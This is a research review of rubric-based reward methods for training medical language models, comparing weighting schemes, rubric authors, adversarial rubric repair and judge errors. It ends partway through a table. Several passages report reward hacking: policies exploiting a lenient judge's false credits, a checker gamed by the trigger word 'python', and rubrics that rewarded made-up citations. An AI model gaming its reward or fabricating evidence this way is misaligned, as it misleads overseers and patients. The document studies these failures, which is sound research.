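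Gunjal and colleagues also chose the size of this weight. The model that wrote the rubrics gave each criterion a number as well as a label, with 5 for Essential criteria and −1 or −2 for Pitfalls. On that scale, a Pitfall counts for at most two-fifths as much as an Essential criterion, but Gunjal and colleagues raised this to nine-tenths in training.

Adjusting weights may help less than the example suggests. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and varied only how the verdicts were combined. Neither weighting the criteria nor arranging them in a hierarchy consistently improved evaluation accuracy, and one weighting scheme gained only 0.27 percentage points. But the experiment tested evaluation, where an occasional wrong ranking changes the average very little, whereas a policy in training can learn to produce the kind of answer that the weights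 overvalue.

### A right-or-wrong check as a rubric with one criterion

The explicit formula also covers the automatic checks that developers use for mathematics and examination questions. Suppose a rubric has one criterion with a weight of 1, and an answer meets it by matching the stored solution y*. The sum then has a single term:

r = (1 × match(y, y*)) / 1 = match(y, y*)

This is the reward that the KMed team's script gives on examination questions, so no judge is needed.

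If the correct dose were the only criterion in the bicarbonate example, B would score 1 and A would score 0. This would rank the two answers correctly, but the policy would get no credit for warning about overcorrection. It would also learn nothing from a group in which all 16 doses were wrong, since every reward would be zero. The seven-item rubric can still separate those answers by their working and their warnings. This partial credit helps on hard questions, but it also allows A to outscore B despite giving the wrong dose.

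Developers can use both answer checks and rubrics as rewards. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that used answer checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and the combination outperformed either reward alone. The KMed team similarly trained separate specialist models, using answer checks for examination questions and diagnoses and rubrics for consultations. They then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists had learned.

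### The experiments in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba, separately for each combination of field and reward method. The medical set has 20,166 prompts and the science set 20,625. The prompts come from collections of reasoning problems and average about 50 words. Half of the medical prompts concern diagnosis. The medical prompts are more like examination questions than the conversations in HealthBench, so the medical test required the model to handle a different format from its training prompts.

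The main comparison was between five ways of obtaining a reward from the same judge.

| Method | What the judge uses besides the prompt and answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Nothing | One score from 1 to 10 |
| Reference rating | A reference answer | One score from 1 to 10 |
| Generic rubric | The same four criteria for every prompt | Unweighted share of criteria met |
| Explicit | An instance-specific rubric | Weighted share of criteria met |
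| Implicit | An instance-specific rubric | One score from 1 to 10 |

Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method outperformed the direct rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. These are relative gains. Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards*, a summary of the paper's first version, gives the scores behind an earlier figure of 28%. On a 1,000-conversation sample of HealthBench, a model trained with the direct rating scored 24.9 and one trained with implicit aggregation scored 31.9, a gain of seven points. On GPQA-Diamond, 7% would be about two and a half points for a model that started at 35%.

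The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller, but the judge had less influence on it. A script extracts the chosen option from each answer, and a language model is used only if the script fails. The researchers averaged ten runs and shuffled the options so that their order wouldn't help the model being tested. But they had chosen the science prompts to match the subjects in GPQA-Diamond. The gain is therefore evidence that rubric training on free-form answers also helps with multiple-choice questions in familiar subjects.

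Much of the benefit on HealthBench seems to come from showing the judge a reference answer. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others. Training with the direct rating gave a score of 23.9, compared with 31.7 for the reference rating and 35.9 for implicit aggregation. The reference answer therefore produced 7.8 of the 12 points gained, and converting it into criteria added the other 4.2. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well as generated ones. Training the policy to imitate expert answers, without a reward, gave a score of only 20.4.

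The generic rubric did worse than the instance-specific ones. It had four equally weighted criteria, which required an answer to be correct, complete, concise and useful. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that such a list misses the requirements of individual prompts and the mistakes common in answers to them.

The generic rubric had other disadvantages. It contained nothing from the reference answer, so the judge had to rely on its own knowledge to check whether a dose was correct, as it did for the direct rating. Four equally weighted verdicts also allow only five possible rewards, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, which makes ties common. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Testing a generic rubric together with a reference answer would have helped.

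### Explicit against implicit scoring

Implicit aggregation had the best overall results in the Scale AI experiments. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to inspect but brittle and hard to tune, and leave the choice to developers. The newer *KMed-31B Technical Report* compares the methods on a much larger policy. The team trained their consultation specialist with each method for 200 steps, then scored it with and without the length adjustment that OpenAI introduced for HealthBench Professional.

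| Aggregation | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| Implicit | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

Explicit aggregation scores higher than implicit aggregation on both tests without a length adjustment, but lower on both with one. By the end of training, its answers were about twice as long. The adjustment formula implies that answers on HealthBench Professional averaged roughly 10,100 characters with explicit aggregation and 5,600 with implicit.

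The size of the penalty is debatable, but the reversal would hold with a much smaller one. Implicit aggregation would stay ahead on HealthBench Professional with a penalty a little over a third as large, and on HealthBench Hard with one about a fifth as large.

The team suggests that a weighted sum keeps rewarding each extra criterion an answer meets, whereas a judge giving one overall score may stop raising it once the answer seems good enough. The training data fit this explanation. At step 200, the policy's answers met 89.6% of the positive criteria under explicit aggregation, compared with 72.9% under implicit aggregation. The team chose implicit aggregation for the final model.

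### Whether rubrics help weaker judges

A judge reads every answer in every group, so developers want a small, cheap one. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics make this practical, using 3,027 pairs of medical answers. Each pair contained an answer approved by a clinician and a copy that OpenAI's o3 model had made worse, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. People then checked that the copy was worse.

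Judges of different sizes rated both answers from 1 to 10, and a judge was correct if it rated the approved answer higher. Rubrics improved accuracy at every size, and most for small judges. Scale AI reports that with rubrics, accuracy stayed high even for the smallest judges, while small judges without rubrics did poorly.

This test is easier than the judge's job in training. The worse answer had a deliberately introduced fault, and a rubric based on a good reference answer is likely to mention the detail that an edit removed. In training, two answers from the same policy may differ in ways the rubric's author never considered. The accuracy measure also gives no credit for ties, so rubrics could have helped partly by spreading out the ratings.

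The researchers also trained policies with four different judges, which is a more direct test. The table gives the resulting scores.

| Judge used in training | With a rubric | Direct rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

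The smallest judge benefited most from rubrics, as expected. But with rubrics it also produced a better policy than the judges two and four times its size, which is hard to explain except by variation between training runs. Differences of about a point in this table therefore mean little. The relative gain with GPT-4o-mini is only about 10%, well below the headline figure of 31%.

### The missing comparison and the shared judge

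*Rubrics as Rewards* presents rubrics as an alternative to reward models trained on preference labels, but none of its reinforcement learning baselines used such a model. They all took their rewards from the same off-the-shelf judge. The results support giving a judge explicit criteria, but they do not show that criteria work better than preference labels from clinicians.

*OpenRubrics* (2026) derives rubrics by contrasting preferred and rejected answers, and discards those that do not reproduce the original preference. A reward model that uses these rubrics outperformed others of similar size by 8.4% on tests of reward models, and policies trained with it also improved on biomedical benchmarks. Since the rubrics came from preference labels, this result supports using those labels differently rather than abandoning them.

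The other limitation is that GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation. If it tends to accept vague mentions as meeting a criterion, the policy can learn to produce them, and the same judge will then reward them in the evaluation. This is a practical concern because Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini disagreed with a panel of stronger models on about 17% of medical verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues suggested that explicit criteria might be harder to exploit than a learned score, but they did not test this.

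The KMed team used one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to score answers during training and another, GPT-5-mini, to grade the finished model against physicians' rubrics. In the version without a reasoning trace, the stage that used fixed rubrics and implicit aggregation raised the specialist's score by 12.5 points on HealthBench Hard and 12.2 on HealthBench Professional, the largest gains of any training stage. Gains this large under a different judge are unlikely to come only from one model's grading habits. But the team did not train a version with direct ratings for comparison, and these scores are not adjusted for length.

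## Who writes the criteria: experts, reference answers or models

A group of 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics. Few developers can pay for that much expert time, and a training set may contain several times as many prompts as the benchmark. A language model can instead write the criteria from a reference answer, existing rubrics, or pairs of better and worse answers. This costs far less than having a physician write a rubric for every prompt, but the criteria may lack some of the expert knowledge that makes physicians' rubrics useful.

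### The same prompts with different authors

In the experiment described earlier, Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians' rubrics with model-generated ones by training policies on HealthBench conversations and testing them on 1,000 others. They trained one policy with the rubrics physicians had already written for the training conversations and two more with rubrics that a model generated for the same conversations, once with a reference answer and once without. The judge used implicit aggregation in all three cases.

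| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with physicians' rubrics scored 1.1 points lower than training with generated rubrics, even though physicians also wrote the rubrics used in the test. This gap is too small to show that generated rubrics are better. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same set-up as the last row scored 37.2%, so two runs of one method can differ by more than 1.1 points.

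Expert knowledge still mattered because it reached the generated rubrics through the reference answers. Rubrics generated without those answers improved on the direct rating by 8.1 points, barely more than giving the judge a reference answer and no rubric. Combining criteria with a reference answer did better than using either alone. A good answer therefore seems to give a model enough material to write a rubric about as useful as a physician's. This makes rubrics cheaper to produce wherever a dataset already includes reference answers, as the collections behind the researchers' larger medical training set did.

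Using a stronger model to write the rubrics can partly make up for a missing reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without references. The policy trained on GPT-4o's rubrics scored 34.2%. The other five models, which ranged from o3-mini to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model was no larger than the policy it helped to train, but its rubrics still led to a score eight points higher than direct rating did.

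Models were less successful at writing prohibitions, called Pitfall criteria. Removing all of these from the generated rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%, whereas keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing a useful pitfall requires predicting the mistakes the model being trained will make, which takes experience in the field. Many pitfalls were also worded ambiguously, which may have contributed.

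### Reusing criteria that physicians have already written

Many of the HealthBench criteria overlap. One may forbid inventing details about the patient and another inventing a laboratory result, though both concern unsupported information. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, used this overlap to build a short list of criteria that could serve many prompts. They started with the physicians' criteria for one group of conversations, the health data tasks, in which a model interprets laboratory results or writes clinical notes. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and the researchers cleaned up the groups by hand and wrote one general criterion for each, 29 in all.

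Most of the 29 criteria are irrelevant to any one conversation. For example, a criterion about the format of a clinical note doesn't apply to a question about guidelines. A language model therefore rates each criterion's relevance to the prompt on a five-point scale, and only the high-scoring ones count. The table compares the resulting rubric with the others in the study. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads, so the third column also indicates how much computation each rubric takes.

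| Rubric | Criteria per conversation | Length in tokens | New work for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion on following instructions | 1 | 15 | None |
| Five general criteria | 5 | 158 | None |
| Generated by GPT-4.1 | 7.8 | 243 | A model writes the rubric |
| Selected from the list of 29 | 11.5 | 431 | A model selects criteria |
| Written by physicians | 10.5 | 453 | A physician writes the rubric |

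Yang and colleagues trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on each kind of rubric, and GPT-4.1 then graded the models' answers against physicians' rubrics. On new health data tasks, the selected criteria worked about as well as the physicians' rubrics and better than the other three kinds. They also gave the best results on CSEDB, a Chinese test with its own rubrics. This result is more convincing because the 29 criteria did not come from CSEDB.

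The smaller model scored 34.5 on health data tasks with selected criteria and 5.1 with all 29. The models could read the criteria in their prompts, so they may have benefited from clearer instructions as well as from a better reward. GPT-5, which the researchers did not train, scored 59.7 with the selected criteria in its prompt and 48.6 with the full list.

The lower cost is plausible, but the study does not measure the saving. Its list of criteria also condenses work that HealthBench's physicians had already done, so a field without such a collection would have to pay for one first. Every criterion counts equally, so a dangerous fault lowers the reward no more than a minor one. The researchers trained each version only once.

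Physicians' rubrics can also be reused as examples. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Linus and colleagues, 2025) puts the HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset into a searchable database, together with their criteria. For each new medical dialogue, the system finds the most similar conversations and criteria, and a language model uses them as a guide to write a new rubric, with instructions not to copy them. This produced 25,020 criteria for 2,082 dialogues, or about 12 each, without new work by physicians.

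The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these rubrics and on two larger sets. The table gives its scores on HealthBench Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The last row is Baichuan-M2, a 32-billion-parameter medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. In its technical report, Baichuan attributes the model's medical ability to a "large verifier system".

| Model | Total | Accuracy | Completeness | Context awareness | Communication |
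|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.0 | 24.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 57.5 |
| Trained on 2,000 dialogues | 27.5 | 31.8 | 38.1 | 16.8 | 45.3 |
| Trained on 8,000 dialogues | 33.6 | 33.6 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 46.7 |
| Trained on 28,000 dialogues | 37.3 | 38.1 | 48.9 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 19.3 | 51.6 |

The total score rose by 30 points, but completeness improved far more than accuracy, and communication got worse. The trained model overtook Baichuan-M2, which is eight times its size, on the total score but stayed behind it on accuracy and communication. It also had the advantage of training on criteria modelled on HealthBench's own, though not on the Hard conversations themselves.

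Many of the generated criteria were unnecessary. Wang and colleagues had the starting model answer each dialogue eight times and dropped the criteria that it nearly always met. Under a stricter judge, the model trained with the remaining 14,411 of the 25,020 criteria scored 19.9, compared with 20.2 for the full set. Cutting the dialogues down to the 701 hardest lowered the score to 14.5. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to cover more dialogues than to write more criteria for each.

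### Safety criteria that the other criteria cannot outweigh

Even when criteria are reused, good marks elsewhere can make up for a dangerous mistake. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing each rubric into three tiers. Proficiency criteria cover accuracy and completeness, excellence criteria give a bonus for qualities such as empathy, and safety criteria act as a veto. Of two answers, the one with fewer safety violations wins. Proficiency decides only if they have the same number of violations, and excellence only if proficiency is equal too.

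GRPO needs a single number for each answer, so the researchers also give a formula:

r = clip(P + αE, 0, 1 + β) − λV

P is the weighted share of proficiency criteria met (from 0 to 1), E is the number of excellence criteria met, and V is the number of safety violations. The clip keeps the first part between 0 and 1 + β, where β leaves room for the bonus, so an answer without violations cannot score below zero. The penalty λ is at least 1 + β, so an answer with even one violation cannot score above zero.

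For example, suppose β is 0.2, λ is 1.2, and the insulin rubric treats invented clinical information as a safety violation. A reply that meets all four requirements but invents a detail would score 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. A safe but incomplete reply that only explains why doctors prescribe insulin and advises consulting a clinician would score 9/22, or 0.41. HealthBench's rule reverses this ranking and gives the reply with the invented detail 0.64.

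A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more serious, because a false alarm cancels all of an answer's points, whereas under a weighted sum it would deduct only a few. Geng and colleagues trained a reward model to check the criteria. On their own test, its safety verdicts had a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 86.8%, so about one in twelve of the violations it reported was a false alarm, and it missed about one in eight of the actual violations.

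In this project, Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafted rubrics for about 50,000 prompts, following a template from medical experts. In each round, physicians corrected factual errors and omissions in a batch of 500 rubrics, which then became examples for the next round. In the end, 96.4% of the rubrics passed expert review. Correcting drafts is probably the most practical use of expert time among these methods, since each correction can improve thousands of later rubrics.

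Training improved the policy less than the abstract suggests. The abstract attributes gains of 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety compliance to training, but these figures almost exactly match the new reward model's lead over an untrained Qwen3-8B at judging pairs of answers (86.55% against 64.30% overall, and 87.39% against 65.64% on safety). They therefore seem to measure how much better the reward model judges answers, rather than how much the policy's own answers improved.

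Geng and colleagues report that their policy's answers scored 53.6 on HealthBench, clearly higher than the 47.4 and 46.3 scored by policies trained with the methods of Wang and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues, respectively. However, a single overall score cannot show whether the veto served its purpose of making unsafe answers rarer.

### Criteria from preference pairs

Preference labels are another source of expertise, although they show only which answer was better, not why. *OpenRubrics* derives criteria by contrasting the preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rubrics that reproduce the label. Some criteria are "hard rules", which restate explicit requirements in the prompt, and others are "principles", which describe more general qualities of the better answer.

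A pair of 8-billion-parameter models outperformed reward models of similar size. One was trained to write rubrics from the prompt alone, and the other to judge answers using those rubrics. The pair averaged 70.1 on tests of reward models, compared with 57.7 when the same base model did both tasks without this training. These tests mostly cover chat and instruction-following, so they provide little evidence about medical judgement.

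The weakness of this approach is that its check shows whether a rubric can explain a label, not whether the label was right. If labellers preferred an answer because it was longer, a criterion such as "gives a detailed explanation" would reproduce their choice and pass. The medical part of the dataset has another problem, because no clinician chose the better answers. Three open models wrote the answers and two general reward models ranked them, so the criteria reflect what those reward models score highly, including any bias they learned from ordinary chat data.

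### Rubrics that change during training

The rubrics described so far stay fixed while the policy learns. As the policy improves, it meets some criteria every time and may learn to satisfy loosely worded ones without doing what their writers intended. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) therefore adjusts the rubric at intervals, starting with physicians' criteria for HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset.

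The first adjustment changes the weights. The method pools criteria of similar importance into groups, since one criterion from one conversation provides too little data, and measures how often the policy fails each group. A criterion's weight is w = ω·e^τ, where ω is the base weight for its level of importance and τ starts at zero. After each stage of training, τ changes by

η × (the group's failure rate − the average failure rate)

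If η is 0.5 and a group fails 60% of the time when the average is 40%, its τ rises by 0.1 and its weight by about 10%. Limits on τ prevent a desirable extra from outweighing a requirement.

The second adjustment changes the wording. A model reads the policy's recent answers and rewrites a criterion that has proved ambiguous. "Considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The new wording must bring the judge's verdicts on separate answers closer to those of a panel of stronger models, and a further check must confirm that the original requirement has not changed. Over a full run, the method revised 45% of 10,448 HealthBench criteria at least once, and the average criterion grew from 41 words to 46.

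The results depend on which training method is the baseline. The table shows accuracy scores on HealthBench Hard. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Policy | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

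MetaRubric beats plain GRPO by two to three points in each row. It beats Dr. GRPO by less than a point in two rows and scores slightly lower in the third. Fan and Yoon trained each version with a single random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance. A developer might get most of the benefit by changing only the training algorithm.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B from the beginning with the finished rubric, and it scored 9.0, lower than with plain GRPO. They conclude that a rubric helps most when it targets the policy's current mistakes, so criteria written for late in training work poorly at the start. That explanation is reasonable, but without repeated runs it is equally possible that the revisions did not improve the rubric.

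### Testing a rubric with an adversary

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, removed almost all human input. Their system writes its own prompts and rubrics, and learns without reference answers, preference labels or physicians' criteria. A model receives a general description of the kind of task, invents requests a clinician might make, and retrieves passages from medical databases. It then writes the finished task and a short rubric based on those passages, usually with three requirements and often one prohibition.

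Before training on a task, the system has a model that can see the rubric act as an adversary and write an answer meant to score as high as possible while being as useless as possible. The adversary must leave out anything that requires medical knowledge, such as a dose or a decision, and may not invent facts. It can still name the right topics, repeat the request as headings and recommend specialist advice. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric, and the judge scores both.

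The rubric passes only if the honest answer leads by at least 0.20, on a scale where 1 means all the available points. Nearly 99% of the generated task-rubric pairs failed. The test is strict, because the adversary can read the rubric and the honest writer cannot, and even an honest lead of 0.19 counts as a failure. But few failures were that close. Among 2,796 tasks that the system later rewrote in one run, the useless answer led by 0.43 on average, and the honest answer led in only 0.1%.

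When a task fails, a model rewrites the request and the rubric together, and a new adversary attacks the result. The system adopts the rewrite only if the useless answer's advantage has shrunk, and it makes at most two attempts. In the same run, rewriting cut the average advantage from 0.43 to 0.01. The honest answer then led in 33% of tasks, but it reached the margin of 0.20 in only 22%. The margin is used only to decide which rubrics need repair, so the other tasks also entered training. Dai and colleagues argue that discarding them would waste nearly four-fifths of the repaired tasks and make the training set less varied.

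The system continues to repair rubrics during training, now using the policy's own answers. A second judge ranks the answers to a task without seeing the rubric. If the answer with the highest reward is not among the best in this ranking, and one of the best received a reward at least 0.15 lower, the system treats the high-reward answer as an exploit. A model then proposes up to five new criteria. The system keeps a new requirement only if the better answer meets it and the exploit does not, and a new prohibition only if the exploit violates it and the better answer does not.

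One task asked how to weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding in an 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, who had fallen several times. A high-scoring answer gave the patient one point for age on a standard stroke-risk scale that gives two points from the age of 75. It also recommended a reduced dose of the blood thinner apixaban without justification. The usual rule for reducing the dose requires two of three risk factors, and only age was known. The original rubric penalised neither mistake. After the repair, the average reward for the policy's answers to this task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

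Another model reads these exploits and the training results, then rewrites the instructions for generating later tasks and rubrics. After seventeen versions, the model had noted that the author should avoid verbs such as "mentions", "discusses" or "considers" and demand a checkable fact, such as a threshold or a comparison.

### What the exploits had in common

Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 exploit cases from training runs aimed at medicine, law and finance, and professional reports. A language model assigned each case to a category. Each case is a pair of answers from the policy, so the exploits came from training, not from the adversary.

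| Category | What went wrong | Medical runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed negatives | No criterion penalised wrong or unsafe content | 33% | 33% |
| Ambiguous rubrics | Loose wording gave credit for a mention or refused a valid equivalent | 35% | 29% |
| Incorrect pair | The supposedly better answer was not better | 12% | 17% |
| Faulty answer key | A criterion was wrong, outdated or too narrow | 9% | 14% |
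| Fabricated citations | A criterion demanded evidence that the judge could not verify | 10% | 6% |
| Missed positives | The rubric omitted something the task required | 1% | 1% |

About one case in six was an incorrect pair, which is a mistake by the ranking judge and not a failure of the reward. In the rest, the rubric very often lacked a prohibition but very rarely lacked a requirement. This fits the earlier finding that generated pitfalls had no effect on training. A model that writes a rubric in advance can list what an answer should contain, but it can list only the errors it predicts. An adversary that is not allowed to invent facts does not reveal the others either, so they appear when the policy starts making them.

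Even so, 81% of the 1,451 criteria that the system added in one run required the correct statement instead of forbidding the wrong one. Such requirements can be too specific. One criterion that gave credit for mentioning the significance of a missed injury near the collarbone was rewritten to require a specific figure, that about 30% of such dislocations compress structures in the chest. An answer that explained the danger clearly but did not give the figure would lose points. The figure came from another model's answer, and the acceptance test checks only that the criterion separates the two answers, not that the figure is true.

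Rubrics that require specific evidence can also reward made-up evidence. Dai and colleagues describe a rubric that required an answer to cite specific studies, including their sample sizes and relapse rates, although no such trials existed. An answer with made-up studies scored 0.69, while one that correctly reported the lack of trials scored 0.14. In these runs, fabricated citations occurred almost entirely in medical tasks, because those tasks often included questions about research.

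### How much the trained model gained

The main test was HealthBench Professional with its length adjustment. The baseline, Generation Only, also trains on model-written tasks and rubrics, but its instructions never change and no adversary tests the rubrics.

| Setting | Untrained | Generation Only | Full method | Gain over Generation Only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-billion-parameter policy | 32.9 | 42.4 | 53.3 | 10.9 |
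| 27-billion-parameter policy | 37.4 | 39.2 | 51.6 | 12.4 |
| 9-billion-parameter policy, with its starting version in every other role | 34.8 | 41.8 | 52.1 | 10.3 |
| As above, without search tools | 24.4 | 38.1 | 42.1 | 4.0 |

The result in the third row is encouraging for developers with little money, since it required neither experts nor a stronger model. When GPT-5.4, the test's official judge, graded the same answers, the first two gains were still 11.6 and 11.3 points. The 27-billion-parameter model also scored 24.6 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 18.8 for Generation Only, and improved on tests in other professional fields.

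The adversary accounts for only 2.7 points of the smaller policy's 10.9-point gain. Dai and colleagues also tested a version of that policy that kept updating its instructions but had no adversary, and it scored 50.6, so the updates account for the other 8.2 points. Besides improving the criteria, the updates adjust the difficulty of the tasks and steer their mix towards that of HealthBench Professional. The system therefore had information about the test's general make-up, although it had no training examples from it.

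Nearly all of the smaller policy's gain came from writing tasks, such as discharge summaries and referral letters, where its score rose from 19.9 to 59.0. Its consultation and research scores each rose by only half a point. Writing makes up 142 of the 525 tasks, so it accounts for 10.6 of the 10.9 points gained overall. Dai and colleagues suggest that a generated rubric for a letter tends to reward the letter's form, and that repairing the rubric shifts the reward to the letter's content. The larger policy improved more evenly, by 9.8 points on consultation, 14.4 on research and 14.7 on writing.

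## When the judge credits criteria that were not met

A sound rubric still produces a bad reward if the judge applies it wrongly. Suppose an answer to the woman starting insulin says only "keep a close eye on your health". That is not an instruction for safety monitoring, so the answer should not get the seven points, but a careless judge may award them. A better judge would correct this error but could not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. In the stroke-risk task described earlier, the judge could apply every criterion correctly and still reward a miscalculated risk score, because no criterion covered it.

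### Which errors do the most harm

A judge can credit a criterion that the answer does not meet (a false positive) or reject one that it does meet (a false negative). In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors, mostly in mathematics and programming. They conclude that the damage depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can learn to trigger the error.

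Random judging errors mainly weaken the training signal. If a judge credits unmet criteria with probability p and rejects met ones with probability q, then meeting a criterion raises its expected verdict by 1 − p − q rather than 1. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the incentive is 70% of what it should be, so the policy learns in the right direction but more slowly. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and their model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

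Errors are more dangerous when they depend on what the answer says. The survey also describes an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept wrong answers that contained the trigger word "python". Training reinforced using the word, which was easier than solving the problem, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

Under GRPO, even an error of this kind matters only when some answers to a prompt receive the undeserved credit and others do not.

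### One judge for training and three for checking

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's reward in medicine and science came from wrong verdicts. One judge supplied the reward during training. At regular checkpoints, a panel that had no influence on training graded the same answers with the same rubrics, instructions and scoring rule, so any gap between the two rewards came from the verdicts. The panel consisted of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

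The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, on either 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts and with either a weak or a strong judge. To choose the judges, they compared several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the model before training. The error columns below show errors as shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly rejected, medicine | Wrongly rejected, science |
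|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o-mini served as the weak judge and gpt-oss-120b as the strong one. The less accurate judges in the table err mostly by giving too much credit, an error a policy can exploit.

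### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can reflect real improvement, wrong verdicts or both. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the policy had just gained. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σ w N R / Σ w N

The sums run over all criteria and test prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, 25 updates earlier. R is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

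For example, suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria in the insulin rubric: explaining why doctors prescribe insulin (5 points), giving instructions for safety monitoring (7) and responding to the fear of needles (6). The panel accepts the first and unanimously rejects the second, while two of its three models reject the third. Only the second counts as wrongly credited, so the rate is 7/18, or 39%. The measure is cautious because it requires the panel to be unanimous.

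The rate would not be zero even if the policy had not learned to exploit the judge. The untrained medical model earned about 29% of the available points under the panel's verdicts. With the error shares in the table, GPT-4o-mini would have credited about 33% of the criteria, and nearly a third of those credits would have been wrong. A rise in the rate is therefore better evidence of exploitation than its starting level.

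### What happened as training continued

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with larger policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

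The rate of wrong credits can rise without answers getting worse, because once a policy has made the easy improvements, wrong credits will make up a larger share of any new credits. The researchers therefore also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The table gives these scores and the panel's reward for the policy trained under GPT-4o-mini, all on a 100-point scale.

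| Updates | HealthBench, trained under GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench, trained under gpt-oss-120b | Panel reward, trained under GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 24.6 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 36.5 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 36.9 |
| 400 | 28.0 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 | 36.0 |

When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the HealthBench score peaked at update 200 and then fell, while the training reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the fall erased 25% of the earlier gain, but their scores imply about 19%. The weak judge was still useful up to update 200, when the two policies were only one point apart. Most of the final gap of nearly four points appeared afterwards.

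Each of these policies comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the difference, but a second experiment makes that less likely. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a different policy, Qwen3-8B, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 updates, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers to HealthBench Hard. The Claude score peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while the GPT-4o-mini score climbed to 72%. The researchers point out that a fixed bias in one judge would shift that judge's whole curve up or down, but could not make the other judge's curve turn downwards.

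### Three ways to earn undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their four runs and sorted them by type of mistake. The paper describes the mistakes without medical content, so the examples below are invented.

| Type of mistake | Share | Criterion | Answer that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|---|
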